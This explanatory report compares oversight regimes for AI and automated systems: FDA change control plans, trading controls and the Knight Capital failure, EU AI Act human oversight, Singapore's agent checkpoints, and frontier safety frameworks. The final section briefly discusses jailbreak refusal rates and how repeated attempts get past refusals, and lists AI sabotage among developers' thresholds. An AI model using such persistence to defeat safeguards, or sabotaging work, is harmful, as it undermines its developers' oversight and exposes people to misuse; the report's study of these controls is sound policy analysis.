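FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts, and the agency kept all three when it reissued the guidance under the same title in 2025.

1. **Description of modifications.** The manufacturer lists each planned change, how often it expects to make updates, and whether every hospital will get the same version.
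2. **Modification protocol.** The manufacturer explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and install the update. It sets the pass marks in advance.
3. **Impact assessment.** The manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together.

The guidance is not binding, but an authorised plan has legal force. A manufacturer that departs from its plan will generally be selling an adulterated and misbranded device, and the FDA can respond with measures such as seizure.

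A plan can't change what the device is for. One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive-care software that monitors signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer retrains the model and finds that it can now predict instability. To advertise this ability, the manufacturer must submit a new application, because the plan contained no test for predictions.

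### An update that fails its test

In the same example, the authorised plan lets the manufacturer retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as it still detects nearly as many emergencies. The FDA uses letters as placeholders for the pass marks, but a plan could fill them in as follows.

Suppose the original model detects 92% of episodes of instability and the plan allows a loss of up to 2 percentage points. The whole 95% confidence interval for the new detection rate must then be above 90%. The manufacturer tests the retrained model on 2,000 episodes kept out of training. False alarms on a typical ward fall from 40 a day to 25, and the model detects 1,820 episodes, or 91%. The confidence interval runs from about 89.7% to 92.3%, so the update fails.

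The FDA expects the plan to state that the manufacturer will record such a failure and not install the update. The manufacturer can repeat the test if it traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. It can't add episodes until the model passes, since a change to the protocol generally needs a new application. With 4,000 episodes, the model would have passed with the same 91%, so manufacturers have a reason to plan a large test from the start.

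This pass mark lets the manufacturer reduce false alarms at the expense of missing more emergencies. A false alarm usually ends when a nurse checks the patient, but a missed emergency can be fatal. A 2-percentage-point loss in sensitivity means 20 more missed episodes in every 1,000. Fewer false alarms may also help nurses respond faster to real ones. A test on stored recordings can't measure that effect, and the FDA asks manufacturers to consider whether they need a test with users.

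The FDA also tells manufacturers to compare each new version with both the original and the latest one. Without the comparison to the original, five updates could each lower detection by 1.5 percentage points and still pass, reducing it from 92% to 84.5%.

### The route back to the earlier version

Suppose a later version passes the test with a 92% detection rate and 20 hospitals install it. It performs poorly with a sensor that was rare in the test data, and its real detection rate is 85%.

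In an appendix, the FDA asks whether the manufacturer will have criteria or a plan for restoring an earlier version, "if applicable". *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), a law firm's summary of the reissued guidance, also lists rollback criteria among the update procedures. The FDA sets no deadline for noticing a fault or restoring the old version.

A workable plan would name the detection rate that triggers a return to the earlier version, the person who can order it and the time allowed. The manufacturer would keep the earlier version ready to install and test the alarms after restoring it. It could also run stored patient data through the restored version to find cases that the faulty one missed. These findings would come too late for most intensive-care patients, but software that analyses skin lesions might find a missed cancer while doctors could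 still treat it.

The plan also needs a way to notice the fault. An analyst needs about 114 episodes to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 92% to 85% with a one-sided 5% test. If each hospital has 10 episodes a week and examines only its own data, this takes 11 weeks. By then the new version has missed about 8 extra emergencies in each hospital, or 160 in total. If the manufacturer pools the data, it has 114 episodes within four days, after about 8 extra missed emergencies across all the hospitals.

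Both calculations assume that staff recognise every missed episode. Pooling is also harder if hospitals use different versions, which the FDA allows a plan to include.

### Evidence after release

Few manufacturers have published plans to collect such evidence. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) examined the public summaries of 692 devices and found that only 9.0% included a prospective study for monitoring the device after release. Some manufacturers may monitor their devices without saying so in the summaries, but doctors and patients can't tell which ones do.

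*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) examined 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. It linked 60 of them to 182 recalls, which were most often due to diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

Early recalls could mean that testing before release was weak, that manufacturers found faults quickly, or both. The other 890 devices are not necessarily safer, because a manufacturer can't recall a device for a fault that nobody has noticed.

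Adverse event reports are even less informative. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic et al., 2025) found 943 reports for 823 devices cleared between 2010 and 2023, and nearly all the reports concerned a handful of products. A wrong diagnosis may never be reported, especially if the doctor accepts it. The FDA acknowledges this problem by asking manufacturers how they will track misdiagnoses that do not count as adverse events.

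In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life. It still had not finalised the guidance in October 2026, when Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that it was a priority for the next 12 months. The agency also plans draft guidance on generative AI.

In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper about medical devices that use generative AI. Covington (2026) explains that the paper grades risk by what the software does, from giving information to acting autonomously, and by the consequences of relying on an incorrect output. Neither scale measures how soon someone would notice the error. The paper also discusses monitoring after release, but FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* warns that the FDA may need new legal powers to impose its ideas about monitoring.

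In the AI Airlock run by Britain's medicines regulator, a team used a tool built on a large language model to explore whether a change plan could cover a switch to a newer model. According to the NHS, the team also examined how monitoring data could trigger a planned change and then be used to check that the updated tool still worked safely.

### Limits on every order

In trading, the main American control is Rule 15c3-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in November 2010. It applies to brokers with direct access to a market, including those that let customers trade through their connection. The EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which has applied since January 2018, sets more detailed rules for trading algorithms.

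| Control | US Rule 15c3-5 | EU Regulation 2017/589 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits before an order | Credit and capital limits; checks for wrong prices or sizes and duplicate orders | Limits on price, order value, order volume and number of messages |
| Testing | No detailed procedure; covered by the general duty to manage risk | Tests before deployment, kept separate from live trading |
| First deployment | No specific limits | Preset limits on instruments, orders, positions and trading venues |
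| Monitoring | Immediate trade reports to surveillance staff; annual review of controls | Real-time monitoring, with alerts within five seconds |
| Kill function | Not named in the rule | Immediate cancellation of any or all unexecuted orders |

Neither law requires a regulator to approve each algorithm. In the EU, a person designated by the firm's senior management must authorise an algorithm's release and any substantial update to it. In the United States, the broker's chief executive must certify each year that the firm's controls comply with the rule.

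An EU regulation requires firms to limit a new trading algorithm's exposure at first, while they learn how it behaves. A firm might start by trading two companies' shares on one exchange, with a maximum position of €100,000. But the regulation does not set these limits, so a firm could choose ones too high to provide much protection.

The five-second alert is an unusually direct limit on detection time, but staff must still understand the alert and act on it. The kill function can cancel unfilled orders but cannot reverse completed trades.

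### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, an American broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, was already subject to Rule 15c3-5 when it lost control of a trading system on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure in detail. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying most of the findings.

Knight had written new code for its order router, the system that divides customers' orders and sends them to exchanges. The code reused a flag that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that Power Peg used to determine when an order was complete, and did not retest the function.

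From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight, and nobody checked the work. The staged installation provided little protection because the orders that activated the flag did not arrive until 1 August.

From about 8:01 that morning, Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

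The eighth server then began to fill 212 small customer orders over and over. In 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold another $3.15 billion short, which it would have to buy back later. Unwinding these positions cost more than $460 million and left the firm close to bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

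Knight's senior staff saw large positions accumulating as soon as the market opened. But their monitoring tool did not show the limits, send alerts or block orders, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The account where the positions appeared had a $2 million limit, but that limit was not linked to the order system. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic limit could have stopped the router almost immediately.

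Instead, engineers looked for the cause while the router kept trading. They suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This activated Power Peg on those servers too and made the problem worse. A manufacturer that restores an earlier version of medical software without testing it with the current system faces the same danger.

Knight could have disconnected the router without knowing the cause of the failure. The SEC criticised the firm for having no clear guidance on when to disconnect it, and found that a second person checking the installation could have prevented the failure. According to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, the expected controls include one that halts a system when its own behaviour becomes abnormal.

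Knight had reviewed its controls under the rule and concluded that they complied, but it had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011, another Knight system had traded on test data and lost nearly $7.5 million, and the firm fixed that system without looking for similar weaknesses elsewhere. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first enforcement action under the rule.

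### Which trades can an exchange cancel?

American exchanges can cancel a trade that is "clearly erroneous", meaning it has an obvious error in a term such as price or quantity. After a sudden market crash in May 2010, they adopted numerical thresholds for how far a trade's price had to be from a reference price. The threshold for a single stock in normal trading hours was generally 3–10%, depending on the share price. For an event affecting 20 or more stocks, it was 30%.

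The New York Stock Exchange applied the 30% threshold to Knight and cancelled trades in only six of the 154 stocks. If a stock's reference price was $20, for example, a purchase at $23 would have stood because it was only 15% too high. The SEC found 37 stocks whose prices moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading, so even serious disruption often fell short of the threshold.

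The high threshold for cancelling trades protects the people on the other side of them. An investor who sold shares to Knight may already have spent the money on other shares, and cancelling the sale would have left them holding both. Knight could reverse its positions by trading again at market prices, so it bore most of the cost of its own error. Other investors still bore some of it, because Knight's orders had moved the prices they paid or received.

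Whether an error can be reversed also depends on how quickly someone notices it. A broker generally has 30 minutes after a trade to ask an exchange to review it, so a broker that takes an hour to notice an error may be too late.

Exchanges have since relied more on prevention. Price bands introduced in 2013 block trades at prices too far from a stock's recent average, and in 2022 exchanges narrowed their power to cancel trades while the bands are operating. The bands would not have fully protected Knight, which built up huge positions in many stocks without moving their prices much. European trading venues must also be able to cancel trades in exceptional cases.

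### What each sector's permission depends on

American medical device rules depend mainly on the severity of the possible harm, which influences a device's route to market. The change plan adds a performance test before each update. Manufacturers are also asked about detection time and rollback, but a weak answer does not automatically reduce the number of hospitals that can install the update.

Trading rules rely mainly on limiting exposure. A capital limit works even if nobody knows what has gone wrong, and it suits a system whose trades are hard to cancel. EU law adds a requirement on detection time, but neither Rule 15c3-5 nor the EU regulation sets a larger limit for trades that are easier to reverse.

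The FDA could borrow the exposure limit. In the intensive-care example, suppose the manufacturer installs the faulty update in 2 hospitals instead of 20. It still needs about 114 episodes to notice the fault, so the update still causes about 8 extra missed emergencies before then, spread over nearly six weeks. The limit reduces the harm after the fault is noticed. If restoring the earlier version takes two weeks, the fault causes another 28 missed emergencies in 20 hospitals but only about 3 in 2 hospitals. The limit also delays good updates by about six weeks at the other 18 hospitals, so it is most useful when the manufacturer can't restore the earlier version quickly.

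## Human oversight as a condition of use

Knight Capital's staff saw the firm's unwanted positions grow but had no clear guidance on when to disconnect the router. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act addresses this kind of failure by requiring that people be able to understand, override and stop every high-risk system. The article applies to listed uses from December 2027 and to products from August 2028. Canada's simpler rule requires a human to make the final decision at the two highest impact levels.

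### What Article 14 requires

Most of the duty falls on the provider. The current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. The provider can build the necessary measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to put in place, or do both. Riskier or more autonomous systems require stronger measures.

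Paragraph 4 lists what the overseers must be able to do. The examples in the table apply it to the welfare agency's software.

| Clause | What overseers must be able to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Know that the software saw few self-employed claimants in training, and notice a jump in refusals |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Keep reading the file after 500 correct recommendations in a row |
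| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Know whether a score of 80 is a probability or a rank |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Pay a claim that the software refused |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Halt new refusals while existing payments continue |

Clause (a) comes closest to a rule on detection time, but it sets no deadline for noticing an anomaly. Clause (d) covers reversing an output but, like the condition for real-world tests, does not mention the output's consequences. Clause (b) requires only awareness, so a provider could arguably comply with an on-screen warning and a training course, even if caseworkers went on to miss many errors. All five clauses apply only "as appropriate and proportionate".

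Paragraph 5 is stricter about remote biometric identification systems, such as facial recognition. The deployer can't act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If one officer catches 60% of false matches, 40 in every 100 get through. Adding a second officer who catches the same share and judges independently cuts that to 16. The gain is smaller if the same blurred image misleads both. A second check also rejects more true matches. If each officer independently rejects 10% of them, the pair rejects 19%.

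National or EU lawmakers can waive the two-person check for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. An officer following a suspect, for example, may have no time to wait for a colleague. But a false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a deportation, so the waiver can remove the check where errors are hardest to repair.

### What the deployer must add

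The provider can supply an override button, but only the deployer can choose who operates it. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer remains free to organise its own resources, and the article sets no minimum time per case or maximum workload.

The deployer must also monitor the system. If the deployer has reason to think that normal use may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. It must also tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them, which gives a claimant a reason to question a refusal.

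The welfare agency also needs records of old decisions to correct them. Article 26 requires deployers to keep a system's logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. If the agency keeps logs for only six months and its errors take 200 days to surface, it will delete the log of a wrong refusal about two weeks before anyone looks for it.

### Before, during and after a decision

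The point at which people intervene affects how soon they find an error and whether they can undo it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a human "in the loop," who approves each decision, from one "on the loop," who steps in on exceptions, and one "over the loop," who reviews overall performance. The person who receives the decision may also appeal.

| Form of oversight | Effect on detection time | Effect on reversal |
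|---|---|---|
| A caseworker reviews each refusal before it goes out | Close to zero for errors the caseworker catches, no help with the rest | Nothing to reverse, because the refusal never takes effect |
| A supervisor monitors refusals while the software runs | Short for faults that change the totals | Can stop further errors, but earlier refusals stand |
| A claimant appeals afterwards | Weeks or months, or never if the claimant gives up | Gives someone the legal power to reopen the decision |

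Monitoring works well for common faults. Suppose the software decides 1,000 claims a day and normally refuses 200. Chance alone moves the number of refusals by about 13 in either direction, so a fault that adds 50 will probably stand out on the first day. A fault that wrongly refuses five disabled claimants a day won't stand out unless the supervisor tracks that group separately.

An appeal can reveal an error that doesn't stand out in the totals, because the claimant knows facts that the agency doesn't. It is also the only one of the three that reliably reopens a decision already in force. But few people appeal against a mistake in their favour, so appeals mostly reveal the software's errors against claimants.

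### The hours that review takes

Prior review is the most attractive form of oversight for an irreversible decision, but also the most expensive. If an agency makes 1,000 decisions a day and each takes three minutes to review, it needs 50 hours of review a day. At six hours of concentrated work per person, that takes nine reviewers. If 5% of the decisions are wrong and the reviewers catch 60% of those, they stop 30 errors a day and miss 20. Over 200 days, 4,000 wrong decisions go out despite review.

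Catching each error takes 100 minutes of review. If the supplier improves the software until only 0.5% of decisions are wrong, the time rises to 1,000 minutes, or nearly 17 hours. A manager will then want to cut the review time, and the reviewers, who now see an error only once in 200 files, may already be paying less attention.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) offers a way to decide when checking is worthwhile. In its test, checking one line of a draft financial brief takes 3 minutes, and a missed error means 10 hours lost. Checking all nine lines takes 27 minutes, so it saves time overall when more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error (27 ÷ 600). At the welfare agency, a three-minute review prevents only 60% of the 600-minute loss, so the break-even error rate is about 0.8% (3 ÷ 360). This method requires expressing the harm from each error in hours, and ten hours may be fair for a payment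 that staff must correct but not for a lost home.

The test also measured how an AI reviewer's catch rate depends on effort. The reviewer caught 32% of planted errors when it could check one line, 48% with three and all of them with nine. This is not direct evidence about human reviewers, but an agency that shortens its reviews should measure the effect on its own catch rate.

Reviewing only some decisions may be more efficient. If the riskiest 200 of the 1,000 contain half the errors, reviewing them takes 10 hours and catches 15 errors, or 1.5 an hour, compared with 0.6 an hour for reviewing all 1,000. However, 35 errors pass instead of 20.

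How well a system's cases can be sorted into those that need human review and those that don't may matter as much as its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. One needed human review of 39.2% of its work to reach a 76% reliability target, while the other needed review of 29.6%. At 1,000 decisions a day and three minutes per review, the second system would require almost five fewer hours of review each day.

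### How many errors reviewers catch

The 60% catch rate in the example is higher than some recent experiments have found. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. They missed omissions about as often as false statements.

In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and caught 44% of planted errors. They caught 55% of the ratings that were off by four points and 29% of those off by two. They also objected to 10% of the correct ratings.

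That false-alarm rate matters when most outputs are right. Reviewers with the same rates would catch 22 of the agency's 50 daily errors and object to 95 of its 950 correct decisions. If they reversed every decision they objected to, wrong decisions would rise from 50 to 123 a day. The experts in the study rarely revised their own ratings after checking the AI's. Reviewers who changed decisions as rarely would avoid many of these new errors but also leave existing ones uncorrected.

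Wrong advice can also make experts less accurate than they would be alone. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, gives several examples in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In one study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, whatever their experience. In another, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written cases, and their choices became less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. Providers often use explanations to help people interpret an output, as clause (c) of Article 14 requires, so they need to test whether those explanations help people reject bad advice.

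Oversight has worked much better in other settings. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. One likely reason is that a clinician who was in the room can check the note against their own memory of the conversation, while a caseworker who sees only the software's summary of a claim has nothing independent to check it against. But in simulations, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each AI-generated draft.

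People and software can also share the search for errors. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews of payments in SNAP, the American food assistance programme, in which AI flags likely errors and human reviewers try to correct them. When reviewers relied on AI flags alone and corrected every real error flagged, 21 jurisdictions reached the study's target. When AI flags supplemented ordinary review, 24 reached it, even though reviewers corrected only 60% of the flagged errors. Ordinary review helps because it can find errors in cases the AI did not flag. No agency has yet confirmed these modelled results in practice.

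### An experiment on discrimination

Some errors are invisible in any single file. Discrimination is the clearest case, because a reviewer who sees one rejected woman can't tell whether the system rejects too many women. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, who work mainly at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether human overseers prevent discrimination.

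In a study of 1,411 human resources and banking professionals recruited in Italy and Germany in 2023, each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done a timed adding task and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they chose applicants who had performed well.

The researchers randomly assigned the professionals to three groups. The first group, of 460, decided alone. Another 474 received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The remaining 477 received them from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans.

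The professionals followed the fair AI no more often than the discriminatory one. When they decided alone, they tended to favour women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into a preference for men. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italians. The fair AI did not remove bias by nationality.

The researchers had told the third group that the generic AI took gender and nationality into account and that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The AI still influenced their choices. Clause (b) requires only awareness, and this result is a reason to doubt that awareness protects the people affected.

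But even when an AI graded one applicant two points higher than the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, though most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The professionals overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences, so a rule that encourages overrides can also reintroduce bias.

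The stakes were a few euros, and the professionals had no manager to answer to. Follow-up interviews with 13 of them suggest that a real workplace might not help, since participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends providing such guidance, monitoring outcomes continuously, and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

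### When oversight excuses a bad system

Ben Green goes further and argues that oversight rules can do harm. The first version of *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveyed 40 policies and found that they depend on people doing a job that, according to the evidence, they can't do. The rules also let vendors and agencies escape accountability for harm. An agency can blame the caseworker who signed a refusal, even if that caseworker had a backlog and only three minutes to review the case.

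Green would make the institution responsible instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. This would be a stricter deployment gate than Article 14, which doesn't require measuring how often human overseers catch errors.

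The strongest reply to Green is that reviewers do catch errors, as the clinical notes show, and that those errors would get through without review. But because the benefit of review varies so much between tasks, this reply supports Green's demand for evidence.

The EDPS's cases show how an organisation can undermine its own human oversight. In Poland, advisers at job centres could override an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories of support, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were responsible for checking automated debt notices, but performance targets rewarded them for sending more notices.

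According to the EDPS, effective oversight needs a means of intervening, access to the relevant information, real authority and intentions that fit the role. Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act cover the first three, but they don't address the overseer's incentives, which were the main problem in Robodebt.

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in 2026, turns the analysis into practical steps, including a maximum workload for each shift, two independent checks of high-impact decisions, and authority for operators to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. EU institutions can use it to assess themselves, but the EDPS states that it is not a formal compliance test. The EDPS also warns that a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly should not go into production. By that standard, software that needs caseworkers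 to correct 50 decisions a day is probably unfit for release, even if the agency hires more reviewers.

#### Measuring the reviewers

A simple measure of oversight is how often people override the system, but it is hard to interpret. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. That rate would be worrying if the system were often wrong, but reasonable if it were right 95% of the time.

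Planting errors shows more clearly how often reviewers catch mistakes, because the agency knows how many errors there are. Airport security does this by inserting fictional threats into X-ray images and telling screeners at once whether they found them. The EDPS checklist recommends similar tests where they don't affect individuals. If a welfare agency plants 50 wrong recommendations and reviewers catch 30, the estimated catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46–74%. With 400 planted errors and the same catch rate, the interval narrows to about 55–65%. The agency would have to remove every planted error before it reached a claimant.

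The checklist also recommends sampling decision logs and gives 10% as an example. As the EDPS noted in 2025, sampling normally happens after decisions take effect, so harm may already have occurred. Errors affecting people outside the sample can also go unnoticed. Sampling suits decisions that an agency can still correct, but irreversible decisions need to be checked in advance.

### Singapore's checkpoints for AI agents

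Reviewing everything in advance is even less practical with AI agents, because one task can involve dozens of actions in a few minutes. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), therefore recommends concentrating human approval on the actions that matter most. The framework is guidance for organisations and has no legal force of its own. The latest version, 1.5, dates from 20 May 2026 and was updated on 5 June.

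The framework lists reversibility among the factors that determine how much harm an agent could do. If an agent can modify data or systems, the organisation should consider "whether such modifications are easily reversed". An agent can rebook a meeting it booked wrongly but can't take back an email sent to an outsider. A change may also be hard to reverse because it creates an obligation, such as a contract or sale.

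This factor then affects what the agent may do alone. The IMDA asks organisations to define "significant checkpoints" that require human approval, and one of its categories is:

> "Irreversible actions e.g. permanently deleting data, sending communications, making payments"

The other categories are high-stakes decisions, unusual behaviour and limits that users set for themselves. The IMDA advises blocking an action by default if the approver is unreachable. It also prefers controls built into the system to written instructions, because an agent may fail to follow an instruction but can't use a tool it has no access to.

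Requiring human approval only for irreversible actions greatly reduces the review work. Anthropic's analysis of agent actions found that about 0.8% appeared irreversible. If an agency's agents took 10,000 actions a day with the same share, people would have 80 to approve. At three minutes each, this would take 4 hours, compared with 500 hours to review every action. The weakness of this approach is that it depends on sorting actions correctly, since an action that the system wrongly labels reversible never reaches a person.

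The IMDA recognises that approvers can become careless. It recommends auditing how often they reject or change an action and how long they take, because few overrides or very fast responses may be signs of rubber-stamping. It also suggests keeping approval requests short, explaining the risk, and requiring a written justification for high-risk actions.

#### How companies apply it

In one of the framework's case studies, the automation company Dayos bases an agent's freedom partly on reversibility. It scored every type of internal IT request on how severe a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether human review was realistic.

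| Share of requests | Reversibility | Example | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Full | Password resets | Act without an engineer, with biweekly audits |
| 30% | Partial | Correcting links between systems | Propose a fix for an engineer to approve |
| 10% | Limited | Security changes | Nothing |

Under this scheme, the harder an action is to reverse, the narrower the agent's permission. Neither Article 14 nor Canada's scoring system guarantees this. But the top row also includes access requests, and Dayos reasons that staff can correct any error in that row without lasting damage. If the agent gives the wrong person access to salary records, an engineer can withdraw the access, but that person will still know what they read. The audits cover only some actions, so if they happen every two weeks, the mistaken access could last two weeks or more.

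Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data company, lets an agent make salary payments, which the IMDA lists as irreversible. Before each monthly run, the human resources director approves the employee records the agent can use and a ceiling on the total transfer. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those limits. One approval therefore covers many payments, as a capital limit covers many trades. A wrong payment below the ceiling could still go through.

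#### The joint guidance of May 2026

On 1 May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on AI agents (CISA, 2026). *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026) is written for government, critical infrastructure and industry. Like Singapore's framework, it is guidance, but it focuses more on attacks.

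The agencies recommend starting with lower-risk tasks and expanding gradually, according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026), a law firm's summary. Doolpa's *CISA, NSA and Five Eyes Allies Release First Joint Agentic AI Security* (2026) reports that the agencies also want human approval for irreversible operations and gives financial transactions, data deletion and infrastructure changes as examples.

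Both sets of examples include payments and deletion. Singapore adds outgoing communications, which matter most to an organisation whose agents deal with the public. The joint guidance also includes infrastructure changes, which is useful because many of them look reversible. An engineer can restore a firewall setting in seconds, but cannot take back data that an attacker copied while the firewall was open.

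## Release decisions in frontier safety frameworks

Before an organisation can deploy an AI agent and decide which of its actions need approval, the developer has to release the underlying model. Developers of the most capable models make release decisions under frontier safety frameworks, their own published rules for assessing and releasing such models. Each framework sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer should have stronger safeguards.

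### A release decision, step by step

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and the Critical threshold if it creates a new kind of risk. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

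A model then goes through six steps.

1. Staff test a version that rarely refuses requests and has the best available tools, because a determined attacker might achieve the same.
2. They compare the scores with levels set in advance. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, judges whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs deeper study.
3. If it has crossed one, staff list the ways it could cause severe harm, choose safeguards against each, and measure how well they work.
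4. The group reviews the evidence and recommends release, more testing or narrower terms.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision. A committee of the board can review it, and the board can reverse it.
6. OpenAI releases the model and publishes its main test results and reasoning.

The advisory group has no veto, and leadership can decide without it.

OpenAI's model Astra went through these steps in 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for cyberattacks. *Path to Astra* (2026) followed 25 days later. By then the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical but that its safeguards were good enough for release.

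Part of the evidence came from jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of the harmful requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past Astra's refusals, someone who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore also uses separate classifiers to check for cyber misuse and places stricter limits on accounts that look risky.

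Astra also exposed a gap in the framework. The 2025 text requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until the company has specified safeguards for that level, but specifies none. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had pointed this out. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. Instead, it paused the work on Astra that fell short of new security controls, described its safeguards in blog posts, and postponed revising the framework. The company was therefore setting the standard when it already had a model that had to meet it.

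### Three developers' rules

Anthropic has revised its framework five times since the start of 2026, most recently in version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Google DeepMind published version 3 of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems; automated research | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research |
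| Who decides | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | A corporate governance body |
| Exception for rivals' conduct | Can relax safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without them | Does not promise to follow its industry-wide recommendations alone | Adoption may depend on whether other developers adopt similar rules |
| Internal use | Some agents; large-scale use at the High cyber level; all development at the Critical level | Models with significantly greater sabotage or research risks than earlier ones | Large-scale use of models that reach research thresholds |

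All three frameworks let the developer judge its own model and make some allowance for competitors. OpenAI can relax its safeguards only if it confirms a rival's release, announces the change, stays more protective than the rival and finds no meaningful increase in overall risk. The reasoning is that withholding an ability protects few people if anyone can get it elsewhere. But a rival that offers a dangerous model through its own website might later withdraw it, and the framework doesn't require OpenAI to restore the old safeguards if that happens.

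Anthropic has gone further in tying its promises to what competitors do. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the company's policy, from 2023, committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. Version 3.0, from February 2026, replaced that promise with a list of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do and a list of what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company argues that if careful developers pause alone, those with the weakest protections will set the pace.

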